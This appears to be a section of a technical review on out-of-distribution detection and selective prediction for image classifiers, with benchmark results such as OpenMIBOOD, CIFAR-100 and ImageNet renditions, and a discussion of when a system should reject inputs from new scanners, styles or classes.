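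The full-spectrum objection, that rejection wastes answers the classifier gets right, applies to new scanners too. A new scanner may lower accuracy only slightly. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that some researchers favour rejection because they think accuracy usually drops too far under covariate shift. Suppose a network classifies 90% of scans from its old machine correctly and 85% from a new one. For every 1,000 new scans, rejection withholds 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones, while the network would make 100 errors on 1,000 scans from the old machine. If the hospital replaces its only scanner, the system rejects every patient's scan and the hospital gets no answers from it.

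The hospital can't do this calculation until it knows the 85%, which is the argument for testing. Measuring it need not take long, though. If doctors check the network's answers on 200 scans and find 90% of them correct, the margin of error is about four percentage points. A good enough result would remove the case for rejecting the new scanner's images. Rare diseases would need more scans, since 200 patients may include only a handful of cases.

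### How OpenMIBOOD classes other scanners and hospitals

Medical imaging researchers disagree about whether images from another machine count as familiar, and OpenMIBOOD includes both positions. Besides the surgical videos, its benchmarks cover microscope images of tumour cells and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease.

| Images | Treatment in OpenMIBOOD |
|---|---|
| Tumour cells from another slide scanner | Familiar, covariate-shifted |
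| Brain MRI from another scanner | Familiar, covariate-shifted |
| Brain MRI of another type (T2-weighted instead of T1-weighted) | Familiar, covariate-shifted |
| Brain CT of people from the same study | Out-of-distribution |
| Surgical videos from other hospitals | Left out |

A scan from another machine is therefore called in-distribution. But Gutbrod and colleagues object to the full-spectrum test, which groups such scans with ordinary ones, and they measure how well a detector can separate the two. They argue that privacy often limits the training data in medicine, so making a network robust to every machine may be harder than recognising when the machine has changed. They want researchers to measure robustness and detection separately. Their argument supports building detectors for covariate shift, but it doesn't commit them to withholding the classifier's answer for every scan that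 such a detector flags.

The CT scans keep the labels "healthy" and "Alzheimer's", so the usual definition would make them covariate-shifted. Gutbrod and colleagues count them as out-of-distribution because CT shows the shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly. They treat any change of context as out-of-distribution if it is large enough to make unreliable answers likely, so their definition already depends partly on whether the network can be expected to answer correctly. The COVID benchmark in the full-spectrum study also treated CT images as inputs to reject.

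Detectors varied greatly in how well they separated ordinary test images from the shifted images that OpenMIBOOD calls familiar. The table gives their AUROCs. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, and ViM combines features from the next-to-last layer with the network's outputs.

| Detector | Tumour cells, other scanners | Surgical frames with smoke | Brain MRI, other scanner or type |
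|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 99.19% | 65.05% | 100.00% |
| ViM | 59.73% | 72.39% | 98.82% |
| MSP | 53.37% | 32.04% | 36.95% |

MDSEns had an advantage because it sets its layer weights using examples of both familiar and out-of-distribution images. MSP did worse than guessing on the smoke and the brain scans, which means the networks tended to be more confident about the shifted images than about ordinary ones. A hospital that relied on low confidence to catch a change of scanner would miss it. Whether that does any harm depends on how many of the confident answers are right, which the main results don't show because their classification scores cover only ordinary test images.

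### Telling the user without withholding the answer

Gokhale, Feinglass and Yang (2022) argue in *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity* that reliable decisions require more than accuracy on unfamiliar styles. For transparency, a system should also be able to indicate that an image comes from a domain it has never seen. This reason for detecting covariate shift applies even when the answer is correct. If a classifier correctly called a drawing a horse, its user would still have reason to know that it had learned only from photographs.

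To test for this, they took datasets that other researchers use to measure robustness, trained a classifier on one domain of each, and tested whether detectors could recognise inputs from the other domains. In PACS, for example, the classifier learns from photographs, and the detector has to flag paintings, cartoons and sketches. Three detectors that had beaten MSP at finding new classes, including ODIN and the energy score, did worse than MSP on all three image datasets.

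The paper's own method, DIS, blends the test image with 16 training images. It starts with the test image alone and adds the training images in steps of 5%, up to 20%. At each step it records the average probability that the classifier still gives to its original answer. The area under the resulting curve is the detection score, and a low score marks the image as coming from an unfamiliar domain. DIS did best on all three image datasets.

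They also adapted the method to text, training a classifier on Yelp reviews and testing it on reviews from three other sources. DIS had the best average AUROC, 75.4% against 69.4% for MSP, though MSP did better on IMDB film reviews. DIS's average FPR95 was 78.6%, so users who assumed that unflagged texts were familiar would be wrong about most reviews from the new sources.

Transparency is a reason to warn the user, which a system can do while still showing its answer. A doctor might see "pneumonia, 82%", followed by a note that the classifier has never been tested on this scanner. If the system rejected every shifted input, the doctor would see only that it had declined to answer. Both designs need the same detector, but with a warning the doctor can still use a correct answer and may also be influenced by a wrong one.

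That influence can be strong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. They first worked without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see either all of the AI's predictions or only those it had not withheld. When a prediction was withheld, clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few where it was correct but the researchers withheld it to imitate an imperfect detector.

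| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Compared with no AI, the rise in missed treatments under deferral was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in accuracy was not. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral was not a judgement about the patient, but Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have read it as a sign that the condition was absent. They also suggest that the predictions still on display may have drawn attention away from the conditions whose predictions were withheld.

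Only about 11% of the withheld predictions in this study were correct. Under the reject-all-shift rule, the share could be far higher, for example if the shift came from a scanner that barely affects the network. Withholding predictions would then protect doctors from fewer mistakes and deprive them of more correct predictions, and the notice might still lead them to miss treatments.

The study had no group that saw the prediction together with a warning, so it can't show which design is safer. In a wildlife conservation task, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, varied whether people were told the AI's prediction and whether they were told that the system had deferred to them. The message significantly changed how accurately people judged the images, even though the system was the same.

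## Rejecting wrong answers on familiar images: CIFAR-100

Unified open-set recognition (UOSR) depends on the classifier's answer, unlike full-spectrum detection and the reject-all-shift rule. If a classifier of lions and tigers labels a lion and a leopard as "tiger", both answers are wrong, so UOSR rejects the lion (F-) as well as the leopard (N).

Kim and colleagues, who proposed the rule, apply the word "unknown" to individual samples instead of classes, so an image of a lion is unknown if the classifier mislabels it. They wanted one confidence score that ranks correct answers above everything else, so that a system could prompt its user to step in whenever the score fell below a threshold.

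They built one of their tests from CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes fall into 20 families of five, such as orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. The classifier learned two classes from each family, and the other three served as near new classes. Detectors designed for one kind of failure often handled the other badly. ODIN, for instance, was slightly better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) at detecting the near new classes but worse at detecting mistakes. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, did best overall and was also more accurate than a single network (79.45% against 74.43%).

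Kim and colleagues warn against using AUROC to compare classifiers under this rule, because classifiers make different mistakes and so each has a different set of answers to reject. In the invented example, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.97 for the dog, 0.66 for the fox and 0.58 for the dog in shadow. It gets only the first right, and its AUROC is 100%. If a better classifier gave the same probabilities but also labelled the dog in shadow correctly, the fox would rank above a correct answer and AUROC would drop to 50%.

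They use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead. It averages the error rate among accepted inputs as the system accepts more of them, starting with those it is most confident about, so lower is better. The first classifier's error rate is 0 after one photograph, 1/2 after two and 2/3 after three, which averages 0.39. The better classifier's rates are 0, 1/2 and 1/3, which average 0.28.

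### One detector, two scores

Cen and colleagues calculated how much a detector's measured performance depends on how F- is treated. They trained a ResNet50, a common image network, on CIFAR-100 and tested it on 10,000 other CIFAR-100 images and 10,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, which represented new classes. The network classified 73.28% of the familiar images correctly, so the test contained 7,328 images in F+, 2,672 in F- and 10,000 in N. With MSP as the detection score, the three groups compared as follows.

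| Groups compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| F+ against N | 84.69% |
| F+ against F- | 85.68% |
| F- against N | 50.64% |

MSP separates correct answers from mistakes about as well as it separates correct answers from new classes, but it barely separates mistakes from new classes.

Because AUROC compares random pairs, its value for a mixed group is an average over the group's parts, weighted by their sizes. Under the usual convention, all familiar images belong to the group to accept. A random one comes from F+ with probability 0.7328 and from F- with probability 0.2672:

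0.7328 × 84.69 + 0.2672 × 50.64 = 75.59

Under UOSR, the group to accept contains only F+, and the group to reject contains 2,672 mistakes and 10,000 new images:

(2,672 × 85.68 + 10,000 × 84.69) / 12,672 = 84.90

Cen and colleagues report these two scores as 75.59% and 84.90%. The network, the images and the detection scores are the same in both cases, so the nine-point gap comes entirely from moving F- from the accept side to the reject side. MSP tends to give the network's mistakes low scores, which lowers its result under the convention and raises it under UOSR.

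The gap also appeared with other detectors and with video. On a network that recognises human actions, MSP scored 79.72% under the convention and 88.42% under UOSR. The choice between the two can even reverse the ranking of detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared MSP with GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients. MSP's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all familiar images counted as inputs to accept, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) varied the share of misclassified images in the familiar group. As that share rose from none to all, the AUROC of a detector based on how evenly the network spreads its probabilities fell from 89.11% to 65.24%.

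The same arithmetic helps explain why more accurate classifiers often look like better detectors. When Cen and colleagues used varied training images and longer training to raise accuracy from 59.41% to 73.28%, the conventional AUROC rose by about seven points, from 68.64% to 75.59%, but the AUROC for F+ against N rose by only three. Most of the remaining gain came from having fewer mistakes in the group to accept.

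The UOSR score depends on how many images from new classes the test includes, which is an arbitrary choice. ODIN scored higher than MSP in this experiment, 86.69% to 84.90%. It was better at rejecting new classes (88.35%) but worse at rejecting mistakes (80.76%), and new classes made up 79% of the images that MSP had to reject. With 1,000 new images instead of 10,000, and the same separate scores for new classes and mistakes, MSP would score higher, 85.41% to 82.76%. Anyone choosing between them for a real system would need a rough idea of how often new classes appear.

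### Why mistakes and new classes score alike

Cen and colleagues compared the features the network computes and found that misclassified images were more similar to correctly classified ones (0.797 on average) than to new classes (0.733). Yet on an uncertainty score based on distance from the training images, misclassified images were much closer to new classes. The score averaged 0.057 for correctly classified images, 0.158 for misclassified ones and 0.179 for new classes.

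Their toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network describes each image by two numbers. A correctly classified image is at (2, 2), a misclassified one at (1, 1) and a new class at (1, 3). The misclassified image is closer to the correctly classified one (1.4 units) than to the new class (2 units). But if the uncertainty score uses only the first number, with lower values meaning more uncertainty, the misclassified image and the new class get the same score. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1, 1 and 3, which groups the misclassified image with the correctly classified one. The same features can therefore produce either grouping, depending on the score.

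Experiments on ImageNet support this. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training. KNN scores an image by its distance to nearby training images in the network's feature space, while GRAM uses statistics from many layers. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Detector | F+ against N | F- against N | F+ against F- |
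|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

GRAM separates new classes from familiar images equally well whether the classifier got the familiar images right or wrong, and it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones at all. Krumpl and colleagues count this as a strength, because they want a detector to respond to a change of distribution and not to whether the classifier is correct. Under UOSR it is a serious fault, because a GRAM threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers would also accept roughly 95% of the mistakes.

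MSP has the opposite weakness when new classes closely resemble familiar ones. Cen and colleagues tested it on bird species, choosing new species that were hard to tell from those in training. MSP's AUROC for F- against N was 33.73%, so a random new species got a higher score than a random mistake about two times in three. A low threshold on MSP would reject many of the classifier's confusions between known species while still accepting many birds from new ones.

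### Pre-training and outlier exposure

Researchers often improve OOD detection by giving the network extra data. In pre-training, the network learns from a large collection of images before it learns the task. In outlier exposure, it also trains on unlabelled images of other things and learns to assign every class the same probability for them. Cen and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-100, using 300,000 random images from the web as outliers. The figures in the table are AUROCs for MSP.

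| Training | F+ against N | F+ against F- | Usual convention | UOSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.69% | 85.68% | 75.59% | 84.90% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.04% | 84.00% | 84.35% | 88.78% |
| Pre-training | 90.64% | 89.58% | 85.93% | 90.50% |

Pre-training helped detect both mistakes and new classes. Outlier exposure helped with new classes but made mistakes slightly harder to detect. Its gain of nearly nine points under the usual convention overstates how useful it is, because a little over half of that gain comes from ranking wrong answers above new classes more often, which doesn't count under UOSR. The AUROC for F- against N rose from 50.64% to 68.54%.

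*OpenMix* found the same side effect on three other networks. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by one to slightly over two points. According to the paper, outlier exposure packs the images of each class too tightly together in the network's features. This leaves more room between familiar and new classes, but it removes information about which familiar images are hard. Outlier exposure also lowers the network's confidence in correct answers.

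The pre-training result calls for some caution because the network had probably already been trained on many of the supposedly new classes, although they were not among its CIFAR-100 labels. It started from weights trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection, and Tiny ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet. Cen and colleagues suggest that the network may also have been trained on more examples of the familiar classes, which would explain why its accuracy rose to 86.44%.

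### Two failures that need different repairs

An objection to UOSR is that it merges problems with different remedies. If a classifier labels a dog in shadow as a cat, its developers should improve the classifier, perhaps with more photographs taken in poor light. If it labels a fox as a dog, they need to add "fox" to its list of classes, because more dog photographs won't fix the error. They can't tell from a single reject signal which repair to make. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) likewise observes that a system declines these inputs for "subtly different reasons".

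The reply is that the classifier's answer is wrong in both cases, and the person receiving the picture needs a correct one before developers can enlarge the training set or lengthen the list of classes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) calls it counter-productive to expect a safety monitor to accept misclassified training data. In many tasks, developers can also use the person's answer to sort the rejected pictures. A picture labelled "dog" belongs to a class on the list, and one labelled "fox" doesn't.

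Developers may still need to study the rejected pictures together before choosing a repair, and rejecting both failures by the same rule doesn't prevent that. *OoDAnalyzer* (2020), which describes a tool for exploring unusual images, draws on interviews with two machine-learning experts and two doctors. The experts wanted to compare such images with ordinary training images, work out why they were unusual and then decide what to label and add to the training set.

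The reply is weaker when one mistake does more harm than the other, or when the person needs to know what kind of problem to expect. A "dog or cat?" message would help with the dog in shadow but could mislead someone looking at the fox. *Plugin estimators* accounts for the difference in harm by letting the user set how much weight each kind of mistake gets.

Another option, used by Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, is to keep two scores, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an answer only if one score marks the input as familiar and the other marks the answer as trustworthy. The group to accept is still F+, but the system can also record which test an input failed. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of familiar images that the system both accepts and gets right. On CIFAR-100, MSP alone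 reached 67.42 against near new classes, and adding the best second score raised this only to 67.67. Against distant classes the best gain was larger, from 57.03 to 59.16.

Two thresholds can't do worse than one on this measure, because Li and colleagues pick the best pair after seeing the test results, and a very low second threshold rejects nothing. In a fairer trial, they set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the new data, then tested on handwritten digits. Using both scores gave 26.0, compared with 24.9 for the better single score. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have given 31.9, so not knowing which new classes would arrive lowered the result by 5.9 points, more than the 1.1 points that the second score added.

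*SCOD* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this difficulty. It proves that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, no method that learns only from familiar data can guarantee a near-optimal rule for rejecting both kinds of failure. Familiar data include examples of a classifier's mistakes but no examples of the new inputs it may meet. The method in *SCOD* therefore also learns from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and new inputs.

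### Restyled pictures in the CIFAR-100 test

UOSR's reasoning implies that a system should also accept C+ and reject C-, but Cen and colleagues did not set out to test restyled images.

Some familiar images probably got into the test by accident. When Kim and colleagues compared Tiny ImageNet with CIFAR-100, they removed 42 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes because they overlapped with CIFAR-100's. "School bus", for example, falls under CIFAR-100's "bus". Cen and colleagues removed overlapping classes from their video test but describe no such step for images. If they kept all 200 classes and the 10,000 images were spread evenly over them, about 2,100 images belonged to classes the classifier was trained on. The test would then have counted a school bus as a new class to reject, even when the network correctly labelled it "bus".

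The pictures also differed from CIFAR-100 in a way unrelated to their content. Cen and colleagues took resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a set of scenes, from Liang and colleagues. Kim and colleagues found that poor resizing had left artificial noise in both collections, which a detector can pick up without recognising any object. Earlier work reported an AUROC of 98.2% for a Mahalanobis detector separating CIFAR-100 from the resized scenes. With properly resized scenes and 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, Kim and colleagues got 51.76%.

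## Accepting only what the model gets right: ImageNet sketches and renditions

Averly and Chao extend the principle behind unified open-set recognition (UOSR) to restyled pictures. Let f(x) be the class that a model gives to an input x, and let y be the true class, which may be missing from the model's list. Each test input gets a label z:

z = +1 if f(x) = y

z = −1 if f(x) ≠ y

The system should accept inputs labelled +1 and reject the rest. The careful sketch gets +1, while the hurried sketch, the dog in shadow and the fox get −1. The label depends only on the model's answer and the true class, so nobody has to decide whether a pencil sketch belongs to the training distribution.

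### Two assumptions about the model

Averly and Chao describe full-spectrum detection and the reject-all-shift rule as special cases of their model-specific rule, because each agrees with it for one kind of model. If a model classified every familiar image correctly in every style, F- and C- would be empty, and the model-specific rule would accept every familiar class, as full-spectrum detection does. If a model classified every ordinary photograph correctly and every restyled picture wrongly, C+ would be empty, and the model-specific rule would reject everything restyled, as the reject-all-shift rule does.

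Real models fall between these extremes. ResNet50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet's ordinary test photographs correctly, so both older rules would accept its wrong answers on the other 23.9%. Its accuracy is 72.4% on the newly collected photographs of ImageNet-V2 and 24.1% on sketches. Part of the disagreement about restyled pictures is therefore about accuracy, which researchers can measure.

The derivation recovers the older rules' labels but not all the reasons behind them, such as the unmeasured error rate of an untested scanner.

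### What accepting or rejecting everything loses

To show how much depends on the model, Averly and Chao compared ResNet50 with versions of CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Without further training on ImageNet, CLIP classified each picture by comparing it with the names of ImageNet's classes. CLIP-ResNet50 has nearly the same architecture as ResNet50 but was trained differently, while CLIP ViT-L/14 uses a larger network of another type.

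The renditions come from ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 pictures in 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes. The sketches come from ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 for each of the thousand classes. The threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepts 95% of ordinary photographs. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the accuracies.

| Pictures | Model | Accuracy | Share MSP accepts | Wrong answers per 1,000 if the system accepts all | Right answers lost per 1,000 if it rejects all |
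|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renditions | ResNet50 | 36.2% | 71.6% | 638 | 362 |
| Renditions | CLIP-ResNet50 | 60.6% | 92.3% | 394 | 606 |
| Renditions | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.7% | 96.1% | 123 | 877 |
| Sketches | ResNet50 | 24.1% | 65.7% | 759 | 241 |
| Sketches | CLIP-ResNet50 | 35.5% | 78.4% | 645 | 355 |
| Sketches | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.6% | 87.4% | 404 | 596 |

If accepting a wrong answer were as bad as rejecting a right one, a system using ResNet50 should reject all the renditions and one using CLIP ViT-L/14 should accept them all. A system using CLIP-ResNet50 would do better to accept all the renditions but reject all the sketches. The two errors are seldom equally bad in practice, but no single policy for renditions suits all three models.

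MSP's acceptance rates don't settle the matter either. With ResNet50 it accepts 716 of every 1,000 renditions, although the network gets only 362 right, so at least 354 of the accepted answers are wrong. With CLIP ViT-L/14 it accepts 961, and at least 838 of those answers are right. Under the reject-all-shift rule, this would still count as almost complete failure, because MSP accepts a slightly larger share of renditions than of ordinary photographs.

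Whether a drawing counts as a shift also depends on what the model was trained on. Averly and Chao attribute much of CLIP's robustness to its diverse training data. If those data included many drawings, drawing is a familiar style for CLIP, even though drawings are unlike the photographs in ImageNet. Anyone applying the reject-all-shift rule to CLIP would have to find out what its training data contained. The model-specific rule doesn't require this because it treats F+ and C+ alike.

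### Right answers on sketches and wrong ones on photographs

A system still needs a detection score that separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Averly and Chao tested five scores on six models, this time setting the threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary photographs that the model classifies correctly (F+). The table gives the shares each score accepted with ResNet50. The maximum logit is the largest of the network's raw outputs.

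| Score | Photographs it gets wrong (F-) | Sketches it gets right (C+) | Sketches it gets wrong (C-) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.7% | 80.1% | 34.1% |
| Maximum logit | 70.7% | 73.2% | 24.6% |
| Energy score | 74.9% | 72.4% | 25.9% |
| ViM | 78.7% | 63.5% | 17.8% |
| GradNorm | 89.6% | 84.3% | 51.8% |

F+ and C- are fairly easy to tell apart. C+ and F- are harder, because the system should accept a right answer about an odd-looking picture and reject a wrong answer about an ordinary one. The energy score, ViM and GradNorm all accept a larger share of F- than of C+, probably because they respond partly to style. MSP accepts a larger share of C+, as it should, but it still accepts more than six in ten of the mistakes on photographs.

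MSP was also generally the best at separating C+ from C-. Averly and Chao measured this by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the system accepts. MSP had the highest F1 with all six models on ImageNet-V2 and with five of the six on renditions. On sketches, MSP had the highest F1 with only two models, and the maximum logit did better with the other four, though usually by a small margin.

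They also conclude that the more accurate a model is on restyled pictures, the easier its mistakes on them are to detect. F1 exaggerates this, because it rises with accuracy even if the detector does nothing. A system that accepted every rendition would have an F1 of 53.2% with ResNet50 and 75.5% with CLIP-ResNet50. MSP raised these to 69.8% and 80.3%, a far larger gain for the weaker model. It also accepted 34.2% of ResNet50's wrong answers on renditions but 61.7% of CLIP-ResNet50's. The results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, fit the conclusion better. The model classified 44.0% of renditions correctly, and MSP accepted only 19.0% of its mistakes.

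For ordinary photographs and new classes, too, detection generally improved with accuracy, but not always. A ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe, which included more varied images and longer training, reached 80.9% accuracy on ImageNet, yet MSP accepted 66.5% of its mistakes on photographs, compared with 61.7% under the older recipe. Krumpl and colleagues later found that accuracy did not reliably predict how well new classes were detected across their 56 networks. A developer who improves a classifier therefore has to measure its detector again.

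Setting the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ordinary photographs, rather than 95% of all of them, helps in itself. The threshold can be higher because it no longer has to let in as many of the model's mistakes. With ResNet50 and MSP, this change lowered the share of renditions accepted from 71.6% to about 53%. The higher threshold also rejected some correctly classified images, but it still accepted 85.8% of the correctly classified renditions.

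### Other routes to the same rule

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues reached the same rule by thinking about safety monitors, components that discard a network's unsafe predictions before they can do harm. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and out-of-model-scope detection as rejecting everything outside that set. They argue that researchers substituted OOD detection for this task because they believed a network can correctly classify the kinds of input its training data contain.

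One of their objections is that nobody can say exactly where "out-of-distribution" begins. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. Any line between familiar and shifted images along that scale would be arbitrary, but the true labels show which answers were wrong.

They also used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which rejected every image from the OOD set and accepted every image from the familiar set. They tested it with two networks on each of 27 OOD sets, which covered new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks (images altered to make the network fail). Even with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share under covariate shifts and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

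The 7% depends on how many images of new classes the test contains. A network that classifies 93.7% of 10,000 familiar images correctly makes 630 mistakes on them. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector misses 630 of 10,630 errors, or 6%. If it adds 1,000, the detector misses 630 of 1,630, or 39%. So when new classes are rare, a detector with a perfect score on the usual benchmark misses a larger share of errors than it does in these experiments.

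The rule also suggests a small change to how developers build monitors. Many monitors learn what "safe" inputs look like from the classifier's whole training set, including the few images it gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues removed those images before fitting a simple monitor that draws boxes around the training features. Its average recall, the share of errors it caught, rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to choose a monitor's threshold, also uses their definition because it avoids the need to decide what counts as OOD.

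Jaeger and colleagues tested the idea on a wider range of realistic changes, including corrupted images, new varieties of familiar classes, pictures from new sites and entirely new classes. They compared scores from several research fields on six datasets. None of the published methods they tested beat simple softmax scores such as MSP across that range. OOD detection methods did best only on new classes far from the training data, and softmax scores did better on covariate shifts.

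They measured AURC, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over thresholds. The table shows AURC for a vision transformer that classified tissue samples. The dropout version of MSP averages the network's probabilities over 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off.

| Score | Tissue like the training images | Tissue from a new source |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.009% | 6.25% |
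| MSP with dropout | 0.005% | 30.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.12% | 9.51% |

Dropout was very slightly better than the other two scores on familiar tissue but by far the worst on the new source, so a developer who chose a score by its results on familiar images would have chosen badly. Plain MSP was the best of the three on the new source, but that doesn't mean it catches enough mistakes, because its average error rate still rose several hundredfold.

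In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) tried to improve the model for this task. They object that research on generalisation gives a system no way to decline to answer. They also wanted to adjust, without retraining the system, how strongly it guards against each kind of failure.

Their method leaves a trained network unchanged and adds two small sets of weights. They train one set with AugMix to help with covariate shift, and the other with outlier exposure to help with new classes. They then add the two sets together, using a number α between 0 and 1 (0.5 in most experiments) to control how much the second set contributes.

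The tests used 90 mixtures of corrupted familiar images and new classes at each level of corruption. On CIFAR-10 at the mildest level, the method lowered AURC from 5.6% to 2.9%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered AURC from 16.4% to 13.0%.

| CIFAR-100, mildest corruption | Standard network | TrustLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 66.08% | 70.25% |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers on corrupted images | 84.74% | 83.95% |
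| AUROC, corrupted familiar images against new classes | 69.44% | 83.51% |

TrustLoRA made fewer mistakes and was much better at detecting new classes, but it was slightly worse at separating C+ from C-. On CIFAR-10, however, the AUROC for that separation rose from 88.61% to 91.40%. Zhu and Zhang also report that adding the two sets of weights works better than training on both goals at once. It did on CIFAR-100 at the mildest level, but at the next level the jointly trained network did better, with an AURC of 14.3% against 14.9%.

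*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, describes the field as gradually moving from detecting new classes to detecting failures. The recent detectors tested under the full-spectrum rule show that this move is far from complete.

### The same image with a different label

Many labels can change when a new model replaces an old one. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that ResNet50 misclassified with high confidence, so all of them belong to C- for ResNet50. CLIP ViT-L/14 gets 70.7% of them right, which moves about 5,300 to C+.

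This is desirable in a deployed system. A clinic that installs a better classifier should send fewer pictures to its doctors, and a rule that kept rejecting the same pictures would waste the improvement. But the clinic also has to recompute the labels and reset the threshold after every update, because the old threshold may not suit the new model's mistakes.

Detectors that alter the classifier during training are also harder to compare, because the labels change with the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability that the network gives to the true class. On CIFAR-100, it had looked better than MSP with dropout at separating right answers from wrong ones. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and on AURC, which reflects that accuracy as well, MSP with dropout scored 6.7% to ConfidNet's 7.3% (lower is better).

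A more basic limitation is that nobody knows y when the system has to decide. If the hospital already had the correct diagnosis, it wouldn't need the classifier. Researchers can therefore use the model-specific rule to grade a detector afterwards, but no system can follow it directly. Guérin and colleagues similarly describe OOD and out-of-model-scope detection as ways to evaluate monitors, not to build them. The other rules also depend on facts the system must infer, such as whether the picture shows a new class. Correctness is harder to infer than most of these, because the evidence usually comes from the same network that may be making the mistake.

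### Lucky answers

Using the true label even just to grade a detector causes trouble when the model is right by luck. Suppose a two-class model receives 1,000 images, 500 from each class, all too blurred for anyone to read. It guesses and gets about 500 right. The model-specific rule labels the right guesses +1 and the others −1. Yet the model had no better grounds for the right guesses than for the wrong ones, and none of its answers deserves trust. The medical images that Anthony and colleagues call ill-posed, such as one of a lesion hidden under ink, raise the same problem.

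A sensible detector would reject all 1,000, but the rule would count 500 of those rejections as errors. The rule also penalizes a detector for accepting images that the model gets wrong by bad luck. If a model classifies 99 of every 100 clear images correctly and nothing distinguishes the hundredth, accepting it still counts as an error.

These penalties limit how well any detector can score. Suppose a test contains 1,000 clear images, of which the model gets 990 right, and the 1,000 blurred ones, of which it gets 500 right. A detector that perfectly separates clear from blurred images gives all the clear ones a high score and all the blurred ones a low score. Of the 1,490 right answers, 66.4% are about clear images, and of the 510 wrong answers, 98.0% are about blurred ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

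0.664 × 0.980 + ½ × (0.664 × 0.020 + 0.336 × 0.980) = 0.82

If the images contain no other clue to which answers are wrong, no detector can be expected to do better than 82%. The missing 18 points would then be due to chance, so they wouldn't be evidence of a weakness in the detector.

### Accepting on the probability of being right

The repair is to accept an answer when it is likely enough to be right, instead of when it turns out to be right:

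accept x if P(f(x) = y | evidence) ≥ t

The evidence is whatever the system can observe about the input, and t is the lowest probability of being right that its users will tolerate. If t is 0.9, the system rejects all the blurred images, including those it guesses correctly, and accepts all the clear ones, including the few it gets wrong. How high t should be depends on how bad a wrong answer is and how much of a burden it is to ask a person.

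The true labels are still useful for checking a system's probability estimates. If it gives each of 1,000 answers a 0.9 probability of being right, about 900 should be right. But whether one answer is right is weak evidence of whether the system should have accepted it.

For a classifier with a fixed list of classes, this probability is the product of two others:

P(right) = P(class is on the list) × P(right, given that the class is on the list)

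All the probabilities depend on the same evidence. MSP can at best estimate the second factor, because the softmax divides all the probability among the classes on the list. In the invented example, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.66 for the fox. If the chance that the picture shows a dog, cat or horse is only 0.1, the chance that the answer is right is at most 0.066. For the careful sketch, the model's probability might be 0.74 and the chance that the picture shows one of the three animals 0.95, which multiply to 0.70.

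Zhu and Zhang explain that training a network for both factors is difficult because each has a different ideal score. The ideal score for catching mistakes on known classes is the true probability of the most likely class. The ideal score for catching new classes compares how common an input is among familiar and new data. Training a network to catch new classes can make it worse at catching mistakes on known ones, as outlier exposure did on CIFAR-100.

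The probability that the classifier is right is useful only if it describes a group of inputs that the system can't tell apart, such as pencil sketches with an MSP between 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose a sketch plainly shows a dog and the classifier always gives the same answer to it. Given every detail of that sketch, the probability that the answer is right is either 0 or 1, so the repaired rule becomes the original one. A broad group hides differences between easy and hard pictures, while a very narrow one contains too few examples to estimate its accuracy.

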